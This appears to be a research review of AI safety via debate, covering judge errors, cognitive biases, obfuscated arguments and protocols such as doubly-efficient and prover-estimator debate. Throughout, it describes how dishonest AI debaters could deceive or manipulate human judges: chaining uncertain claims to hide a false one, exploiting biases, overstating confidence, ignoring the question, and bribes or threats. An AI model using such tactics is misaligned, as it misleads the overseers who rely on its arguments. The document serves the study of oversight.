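Each earlier pair of turns applies the same formula again. The formula leaves *p* unchanged at (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. When *p* is below that value, extra turns help the honest debater, and when it is above, they help the dishonest one.

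| Chance of a wrong verdict at each leaf | Dishonest debater can force a win: 1 pair of turns | 2 pairs | 4 pairs | 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 6.4% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 48% | 61% |
| 45% | 49% | 54% | 74% | 97% |

A judge who is wrong about 10% of possible debates is useless in the 1,000-leaf example but almost always right here. The difference is due entirely to the honest debater's second option, which the debater can use to avoid a leaf that the judge would get wrong.

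The 38% threshold comes from research on game-playing programs. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of a board holds a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If that square holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. In a long game, the player who moves last can almost certainly force a win if the chance of a 1 on each square is above 38.2%, and almost certainly can't if it is below. The threshold falls with more options per turn, to 16.5% for ten options and 5.6% for fifty. The same formula gives about one in 88,000 for a million options.

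The result applies to debate if a 1 stands for a verdict in favour of the last speaker. With two options per turn, a dishonest last speaker wins a long debate if the judge is wrong at more than 38% of the leaves, and an honest one wins unless the judge is wrong at more than 62%. Between those figures, the last speaker wins whether honest or not. With ten options, this range is 16.5% to 83.5%.

Developers could look for this problem by swapping the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the swap greatly changes the payoffs, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found a significant bias toward the second debater when the two sides spoke in turn.

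Nau studied programs that can't search to the end of a game. They look a few moves ahead, estimate how good each position is, and apply backward induction to the estimates. Nau found that looking further ahead in Pearl's game could make the programs choose worse moves, even though the estimates became much more accurate near the end. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, explain why errors can build up even though each one is usually harmless. If every position has *b* options, an error at a random position changes the result two levels up with probability at most 1/*b*. But the lower level has *b*² times as many positions where an error can occur.

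They also restate a model by Pearl that shows how much the table above depends on every honest reply being sound. If some honest replies would lose even before a perfect judge, the game can be so finely balanced that small error rates grow instead of shrinking. In the balanced two-option game, when the only errors are wins mistaken for losses, a 10% error rate becomes about 15% after two more levels. To keep errors from growing, the honest debater needs many more sound replies than the minimum required to win.

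Chess programs do get stronger by looking further ahead. One likely reason, which Lim and Lee point to, is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, unlike the random squares of Pearl's board. Neighbouring positions in a debate are probably similar too, since two ways of making the same point lead to much the same argument. This similarity can both help and hurt the honest debater. If one version of a point fails because the judge has misunderstood the subject, the other version will probably fail as well.

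### Mistakes that run through the whole tree

The table assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Suppose instead that on 5% of questions the judge holds a false belief that no argument can shift, and on the rest is wrong at a random 10% of leaves. After four pairs of turns the random errors hardly matter, but the dishonest debater still wins on the 5% of questions where the judge's belief is fixed, however many turns are added.

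Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, writes that debate relies critically on exact verification by a correct and unbiased human judge. The calculations above suggest that debate can sometimes do without exact verification, but doing without an unbiased judge is much harder.

Irving and colleagues worried about this in their original proposal. Belief bias can lead people to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Bob may be unable to establish those premises because a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues take the PSPACE theorem as a sign that debate works above some level of judging ability, and say the question is whether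 humans reach it.

They suggest that if humans judge debates poorly, developers could train judges, take a majority vote among them, give more weight to the better ones, or avoid questions that people judge badly. Psychologists have found that cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who resists belief bias, and that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask what they know rather than what they believe.

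If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, but voting doesn't correct a false belief that all five share. The debaters may also learn to reduce or amplify the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues expect best play to include this, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues with handwritten digits shows how a liar can exploit a pattern in a judge's errors. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of an image to a third program, the judge, which decided between the digits they claimed it showed. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered. When a lying program chose some of the pixels, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The researchers attributed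 this to a rule that let the programs reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept an honest program from showing black where an 8 would be white.

People have exploitable patterns too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

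Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that already worked on at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. They also applied the tricks to one side at a time. The honest side could use them too, and if both sides did, the effects might cancel. A systematic error threatens truth-promotion most when it favours falsehood, or when the honest debater can't exploit it without ceasing to be honest, as when exploiting it takes a deliberate fallacy.

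A judge's opinion of the AI system can also bias their decision. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people check a language model's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The experiment didn't involve multi-turn debate, where an opponent would have argued against the wrong answers, but it suggests that judges shouldn't know which side the AI system they are evaluating favours. Recchia and colleagues recommend this as ideal.

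### Debating with a judge whose blind spots are unknown

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. It treats random errors as likely to average out over training and concentrates on systematic ones. Developers would have to show that human judgments have limited systematic error and that the model trained to imitate those judgments adds little of its own. How low the error must be remains an open problem.

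The problem is likely to arise in safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They say debate may not fix this because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy for cases where the judge makes few errors but no one knows where they are. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule that picks out at most a small fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the human judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument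 that would survive any set of errors of that size.

To protect the judge from false claims, the protocol also rejects some true ones. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice's case rests on a majority of 101 human judgments. If 75 support her, Bob can reduce that to 65 and she still wins, but if only 55 do, he can reduce it to 45 and she loses. She also loses if her case has 101 steps that must all hold, because Bob needs to overrule only one.

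The guarantee depends on which set of questions ε is measured over. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate toward the questions people get wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters raise, but they still have to assume that human answers to these questions are mostly right.

Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down. UK AISI suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide which answers to reject. Developers would reset Cliff after each question and test a sample of questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance, and UK AISI has no firm solution to that.

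In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions where nobody knows the right answers. UK AISI replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. This second method keeps the system useful but doesn't ensure that the chosen ε is safe.

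Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. Suppose the judge could say whether a given computer program would ever stop running, and the debate was about one program. The questions relevant to that program would be a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule all the relevant ones. This objection depends on Bob choosing his rule after he sees what the debate is about.

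### The judge's instructions and the judge's motives

Even a judge who makes no mistakes might not give the win to the correct answer. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that judges who care about consequences will choose the winner that does the most good, whatever their instructions say.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a workable plan for reducing the risk of human extinction, and argues that it would be best for the world if he won. The judge has already read the plan and could use it without ruling for Bob. But the verdict is also a training signal, and rewarding Bob encourages the system to volunteer more such information. Bob could begin with "4", but if answers have a length limit, even that would take space from the plan.

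Collman thinks the stakes will always be this high under best play, because highly capable debaters will nearly always know something more valuable than the answer to the question. Bob may not be breaking the rules, because Irving and colleagues suggested that the winner should be whoever said the most useful true thing, and Bob's plan fits that description better than "4" does.

In a reply to a commenter, Collman compares the judge to someone in a burning building who asks what time to have lunch. One debater says one o'clock, and the other says the building is on fire. Hardly anyone would rule for the first debater, and Collman wouldn't want much to depend on the values of a person who did.

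This might be welcome if debaters really did provide the most valuable information they had, but Collman is concerned about training. Developers could no longer steer the system by choosing its questions, and debaters would have much more freedom to find an answer that exploited the judge's biases, such as a promise to save the world. Developers would also find it harder to notice when something had gone wrong, because even a well-behaved system would sometimes ignore the question.

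One commenter objected that a rational judge would refuse to reward such answers if doing so were bad on the whole, so only an irrational or manipulated judge would give Bob the win. Collman agreed that the problem depends on manipulation being possible, but expected best play to exploit inconsistencies in any human judge. Ignoring the question would sometimes be the right choice, and those cases would make the others harder to recognise. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters might also use bribes or threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debaters couldn't carry them out.

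Collman is over 99% confident that the problem exists under best play with this kind of judge, and about 70% confident of not having missed a trivial fix. Discarding the answers from every debate with a human judge doesn't help much, because the verdicts still train the system. A judge who believes strongly in following rules might be persuaded to break them, or might follow them even when an answer contains dangerous information.

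Restricting the answers is more promising. If the only options are "yes" and "no", Bob can't put his plan in the answer, and Collman thinks this solves the problem in practice. The PSPACE theorem still applies, since it already concerns yes-or-no questions. But users may need a long series of questions to get the answer to an open one, and the restriction could even be unsafe when the right response is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

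Developers could also have judges rule on each step of a debate separately. A judge might see 1,000 characters from each debater and be told to take certain conclusions as given. A long argument for breaking the rules would then reach the judge as a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and Collman expects that most judges would keep following their instructions. Irving and colleagues favour short statements for a similar reason. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to take over a judge's mind, and if an attempt takes many sentences, the opponent can point it out. Collman is less sure that 1,000 characters would be too few for a superintelligent debater to persuade a well-trained judge to break the rules.

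## The view that a winning strategy is no use if the honest debater cannot find it

A judge who would rule correctly on every possible debate still can't help an honest debater who doesn't know what to say. Backward induction shows that a winning strategy exists, but finding it may take more computation than any real debater has.

The board game Hex shows how large the gap can be between a winning strategy existing and a player finding it. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so draws are impossible and, by Zermelo's theorem, one player has a winning strategy. John Nash proved that it is the first player, and *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out his argument. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first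 player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone is never a disadvantage, so both players would have winning strategies, which is impossible.

The proof that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex doesn't show where the first stone should go. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, call the result "as elegant as it is unsatisfying". According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), computers could by then solve boards up to 10 × 10, but nobody knew a winning strategy for the original 11 × 11 board. The first player on that board can therefore still lose, even though a winning strategy exists.

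Working out who is winning in Hex is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In theory, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, but only if the debaters play perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for the hardest problems.

### Debates between people

Irving and others raised this difficulty early on, and it became more pressing when Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate each other. Debaters who understood physics argued over short, tricky questions before judges who didn't. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but free-form debates weren't reliable even when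 able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe the tricks that dishonest debaters used and the rules that the team added in response:

- They evaded questions. The rule that debaters spend the rest of the debate on a disputed claim was a response to this.
- They used true claims to give a false impression. An opponent can now dispute whether the claims support the answer, even if each one is true.
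- They let ambiguous words change meaning. An opponent can now question a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate, or with human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part.
- They returned to the same question again and again. Choosing the next topic now costs a little of the debater's score, which an honest debater can earn back by exposing a flaw.
- They overstated their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a liar who says 99.99% looks more accurate than an honest debater 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities by a rule that punishes confident mistakes.

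The last rule works because the rare losses are large. With a logarithmic score, the liar scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false. On average, the liar loses about 0.09 points by exaggerating.

None of these rules solved a problem that had already come up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would reach farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but, despite having written it, couldn't find the mistake.

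### Arguments that nobody can take apart

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that it contains an error, but neither can feasibly locate it.

The simplest example given concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a test that shows the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater says there are no such factors, claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that each is about equally likely to be the false one. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim is false, and keep doing so as the range narrowed, could factor the number.

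The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake without saying where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who insists that it is flawed, and no step that looks wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They are more worried about arguments that look ordinary, because a liar can produce them by a simple recipe. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim, F. The liar picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

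1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. That gives one false claim among four, then one among eight, and after 20 levels one among about a million, and the liar never needs to know which one it is.

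Physics arguments are less tidy, but Barnes and Christiano found that they could build dishonest arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They also wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments. Each already had about 30 claims, and a mistake in any of many places could have undermined it. The debaters barely disagreed about individual claims, with the widest gap between roughly 100% and 96%, but a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

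The experimental evidence is thin. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown that dishonest debaters can make arguments whose errors the honest debater can't find. They had written a number of such arguments and judged informally that the method would work with practice, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

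One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience and is hard to justify to someone without it. For example, an expert may feel that a particular approach to a physics problem gets messy.

### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with 100 sub-claims. One is false, and none looks suspicious. Bob knows that her answer is wrong but has to challenge a sub-claim at random, so he finds the false one 1% of the time. If he does, Alice supports it with 100 smaller claims, one of them false, and he has to guess again. His chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

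Backward induction shows that Bob can win. Once he has challenged the false sub-claim, one of his 100 possible next challenges shows the judge a falsehood, so he can win from there. One of his 100 opening challenges leads to that position, so he can also win from the start. Alice can't avoid this by supporting the sub-claim differently, because any support for a false sub-claim either is partly false or doesn't establish it, and Bob can challenge that. The value of the game to Bob is therefore 100%, yet he wins one debate in 10,000.

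The difference arises because backward induction values each of Bob's positions by his best move, while a debater who can't tell the moves apart gets the average. If one move in 100 wins, Bob's chance of winning is 100% with the best move and 1% with a random one.

Alice may not know where the false claim is either, but the rules let an argument stand unless someone exposes a flaw in it. When neither debater can find the flaw, the one making the argument has the advantage.

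The judge could instead reject any long argument that Bob insists is flawed, but then a dishonest Bob could defeat every long, correct argument. Checking a few random steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks that a 10,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After finding one random step correct, the judge should be 50.0025% confident that the argument is sound. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step, the judge would have to check 9,500 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human could check them.

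A similar example from Barnes and colleagues shows that the method for counting primes has the same weakness. Bob could catch Alice's false total because he knew the true count in each half of the range. Suppose instead that both debaters can count exactly only in ranges of up to 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion, and must estimate the count in larger ranges. Alice overstates the number of primes up to 2⁶⁴ by 1,000 and spreads the excess so that every part looks consistent with the estimates. Each time Bob guesses which half to dispute, about half of the remaining excess is in the half he didn't choose. After 34 guesses he reaches a range he can count, but the chance that Alice's count for that range is wrong is only about one in 17 million.

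Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if debaters could find a flaw by searching at random, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, where a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins can check a "yes" answer, with high probability, from a proof short enough to write out in full.

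*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match the result of checking an argument completely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding them as an area of active research.

### An honest debater with a limited budget

The PSPACE theorem requires only that the honest debater have a winning strategy. In response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also requires that the honest debater be able to carry out its strategy in polynomial time, and that the strategy work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

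Their definition covers yes-or-no questions where Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". A protocol succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- If the answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- If the answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the chance that the judge accepts "yes" to at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. The definition also limits the computing time of the honest debater and the judge, and the number of questions the judge can ask humans. In a doubly efficient protocol, the judge must use much less computing time than the debaters and ask humans few questions, ideally a fixed number regardless of the task's length. The debaters can use human judgment too, but only by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

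Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to find the studies, discard any with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Carrying out the plan takes *T* steps, and some of them, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear, depend on human judgment. As with the circuit of logic gates, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. Here the judge may also ask a human one question to check it.

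If Alice has followed the plan correctly, unlimited computing power doesn't help Bob, because the transcript has no error for him to find. If her final answer is wrong, Bob carries out the plan himself and points to the first step where his result differs from hers. All the earlier steps match, so Alice must have made an error there. Even a far more powerful Alice can only choose where to make the error, and Bob can find it by doing the task once. He doesn't have to guess, as he did with the 100 sub-claims, because he can work out every step himself.

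Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any task that takes *T* steps with access to human judgment, as long as people always answer the same question in the same way. The honest debater always wins, and its computing time grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than *T* itself. For a million steps, log₂ *T* is about 20. People answer a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is.

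They also show that the halving method from the PSPACE proof keeps the honest debater within the same budget. The judge's time then grows with the memory the task uses. Alice can supply the midpoints because the task is short enough for her to run from start to finish.

Alice can propose her own plan and justification, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the plan. The debate then covers whether the justification is sound and whether she carried out the plan correctly. The guarantee assumes that an honest debater already has the plan and justification, so it doesn't limit how long finding them takes. With this addition, the method covers NP and, subject to a further condition, MA, both with access to human judgment. Barnes and Christiano had thought that debaters with limited computation could go no further than MA, so the new protocols don't go beyond that limit, but they require little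 work from the judge within it.

### When people disagree

People may answer the same question differently, so Alice states a probability for each step that depends on human judgment. She might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people and rules for Alice if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

If Bob doesn't object, the debaters settle the step with a random number. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If Alice picks 0.9 and Bob picks 0.35, the result is 0.25, which is below 0.75, so the step counts as "yes". The result is random as long as either debater picks at random, so Alice can't choose the noise to suit herself, which she could do in the original PSPACE debate.

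She could still change every probability too slightly for anyone to detect. In a task with a million steps, errors of one in a million could add up to a different final answer. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the task can be. If every human probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ for some number *K*.

The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of repeated debates raises this to about 98% with 101 debates. The number of human ratings grows with *K*², and the honest debater's time grows with *K*²*T* log *T*. The protocol saves human effort only when *K* is much smaller than √*T*, but in the worst case *K* grows in proportion to *T*.

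The number of ratings can be very large even when it doesn't grow with the task. With *K* equal to 1 and the constants in the written proof, settling one objection takes about 20 million ratings. This isn't a firm estimate of what a real debate would need, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a computer-checked proof with different constants.

Both versions of the protocol also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what the debaters can do.

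### The cost of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because the honest debater can write out the whole computation in steps that a human could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

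An AI system's own reasoning may be much shorter than a justification that humans could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned an efficient heuristic from its training data. The model can apply the heuristic quickly, but a justification that humans could check might be about as long as the entire training set. Barnes told Filan that debaters couldn't be expected to remember how well a heuristic had worked on each part of that data.

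Human judgment is a kind of computation, so under a common assumption about what computers can efficiently simulate, the human version of an argument should be only polynomially longer than the AI version. That may still be far too long. If the number of steps is cubed, an argument of 10,000 steps becomes one of a trillion.

Alice could save most of this work by writing the short version and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If there are 1,000 AI steps and each expands into 1,000 human ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this brings back obfuscated arguments, because the short version can contain claims that neither debater can evaluate. For example, Alice could divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claim that each contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, and Bob doesn't know which.

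*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can really judge such claims. He would multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he can expose a wrong answer. The test works only if the copy can't distinguish his number from the kind that comes up in real debates. One commenter objected that the copy could say it didn't know. Realistic test questions with known answers are also computationally hard to produce for some problems, including certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions. The post leaves open which problems this approach could solve.

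In prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, Bob instead estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one. But the protocol also rejects some correct arguments.

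## The view that restricting fragile arguments lets honesty win again

Some designers of debate protocols treat obfuscated arguments as a fault in the rules, which can be changed. Under the original rules, Bob has to pick out a false sub-claim, so a liar can beat him by hiding it where he can't find it. Two newer protocols require less of Bob and, unlike doubly-efficient debate, don't require the honest debater to write out the whole argument. However, an honest debater can no longer count on winning with a correct argument if a few small errors would overturn it.

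### Betting on the sub-claims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates how likely the answer is to be "yes", and Alice receives a small reward that is larger the more his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
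3. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
4. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
5. The judge compares Bob's new estimates with his old one. If they show that he was wrong in the direction Alice named, he pays her in proportion to the gap. If he was wrong in the other direction, she pays him. If she said "about right", nobody pays.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for higher stakes. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and that judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

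Suppose Bob gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and offers five independent studies, arguing that the claim is true if most of them are right. If Bob then gives each study a 90% chance of being right, his estimates imply that the claim is about 99% likely, and he is penalized for the difference between this and his original 10%.

Because Alice chooses which sub-claim to pursue, Bob never has to name a false one. In the earlier example, one of Alice's 100 sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can pick any of them and say that 99% is too low. If a human then judges it, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

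Bob also has to stay consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If he treated the 100 sub-claims as independent, his estimates would imply a 37% chance that all of them hold. The protocol therefore lets each estimate depend on the sub-claims before it. Bob can say that the first has a 1 in 100 chance of being false, that the second has a 1 in 99 chance if the first is true, and so on, until the last is certain to be false if the first 99 are true.

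The general proof shows that some Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. It starts his estimates at even odds. Whenever Alice could predict the direction of his errors better than chance, the proof adjusts his estimates to remove that advantage, and only a limited number of adjustments are needed. The resulting Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a million.

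Nobody could build Bob this way in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that the proof depends on an exponential-time algorithm and says this is probably unavoidable. So the proof shows that a Bob with limited computation can play well, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him.

### Why the honest prover needs a stable argument

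Alice has to earn more by being honest than by lying, even if Bob lies about her claims. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", Alice says so, and Bob gives it only a 20% chance. If her first reward would have been 1 with an honest Bob, his lie lowers it by 0.8 and raises his own score by the same amount.

Bob now has to hide an error of 0.8. He can do this by giving slightly wrong estimates for the sub-claims, so that together they seem to support his 20%. How wrong they must be depends on Alice's argument. Suppose errors in the sub-claims can produce an error at most four times as large in the claim above them. Bob must then be wrong by at least 0.2 about some sub-claim. Alice picks that one, and to keep hiding the error he must be wrong by at least 0.05 about some sub-claim at the next level and by at least 0.0125 at the one after.

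If the stakes also rise fourfold each round, hiding the error doesn't help him. He loses 4 × 0.8 if the error is exposed in the first round, 16 × 0.2 in the second, 64 × 0.05 in the third, or 256 × 0.0125 when a human judges the last claim. Each product is 3.2, four times what he saved.

An argument of 100 steps that must all hold gives Alice no such protection. Bob can give her correct conclusion a probability of zero while giving each step only a 1% chance of being false. Alice knows that every step is right, but at stakes of 16 she can make him lose only 0.16 for an error of 0.01, which is less than the 1 he has already saved.

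The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. In the version first published, if the probability of each sub-claim changes by less than ε, the probability of the main claim must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), gives the example of an argument where being 90% sure of each sub-claim should make Bob about 95% sure of the main claim. A 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected an error in the main theorem, lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, with ρ now at least 1, and raises the stakes by the same factor. The calculation above uses the revised version with ρ = 4.

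Stability matters only when Alice is honest. If she lies, a suitable Bob can keep her reward close to zero no matter how fragile her argument is. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

The guarantee is also an average over a set of questions, such as those used in training. If an Alice who is always right earns 1 per question, an Alice who is wrong about 10% of them earns at most a little over 0.9 against a suitable Bob. An Alice who maximises her reward will therefore answer nearly every question correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the payoff in any single debate identifies the correct answer, and the few wrong answers could be on important questions. Developers can tell that training has failed if the average reward is below a known level.

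### Reservations about the protocol

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem was. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it was hard to do this without also losing honest arguments. Barnes said the new protocol didn't solve the original examples.

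In the RSA-2048 example, a single wrong step would ruin either side's argument, so neither is stable. Barnes distinguished them by whether debaters could find a flaw. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly check each step of the proof, so they would find any flaw in it. Nobody can check the claims about factors this way. Barnes hoped for a protocol that would accept arguments like the proof and reject arguments like the one about factors.

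Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, thought the result should change more minds than Barnes suggested. Barnes already knew that the problem was losing honest arguments, but Pfau expected that most people who had heard of obfuscated arguments did not know this.

Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge, which they would if they were copies of the same model and Bob could see Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice were a stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

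Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge with a consistent bias, such as thinking every pleasant claim is likely to be true. Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she could steer the debate to places where the judge's opinions contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. Even without a debate, it can make the full argument come out wrong when humans check every part of it.

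The protocol also drops counterarguments, which were part of what made debate appealing. Bob only supplies numbers, and UK AISI lists bringing counterarguments back as an open problem.

### Catching a lie by checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Everyone first agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if applying the rule to her answers doesn't give her conclusion, and she also loses if Bob shows that her case is too fragile. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice splits that one the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a human checks the claim that remains.

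Suppose an AI system has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this claim if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them meet both conditions. If her conclusion is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds that she counted in favour. His chance of picking one she lied about is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or 1/4, even if he hasn't read any of them.

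Now suppose Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If only 49 do, one lie gives her a majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he only has to point out that a single error would reverse the conclusion, and Alice loses.

If Alice's argument has three levels, each as sturdy as the claim about two thirds of the papers, Bob will reach a lie at the bottom by choosing at random in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 claims.

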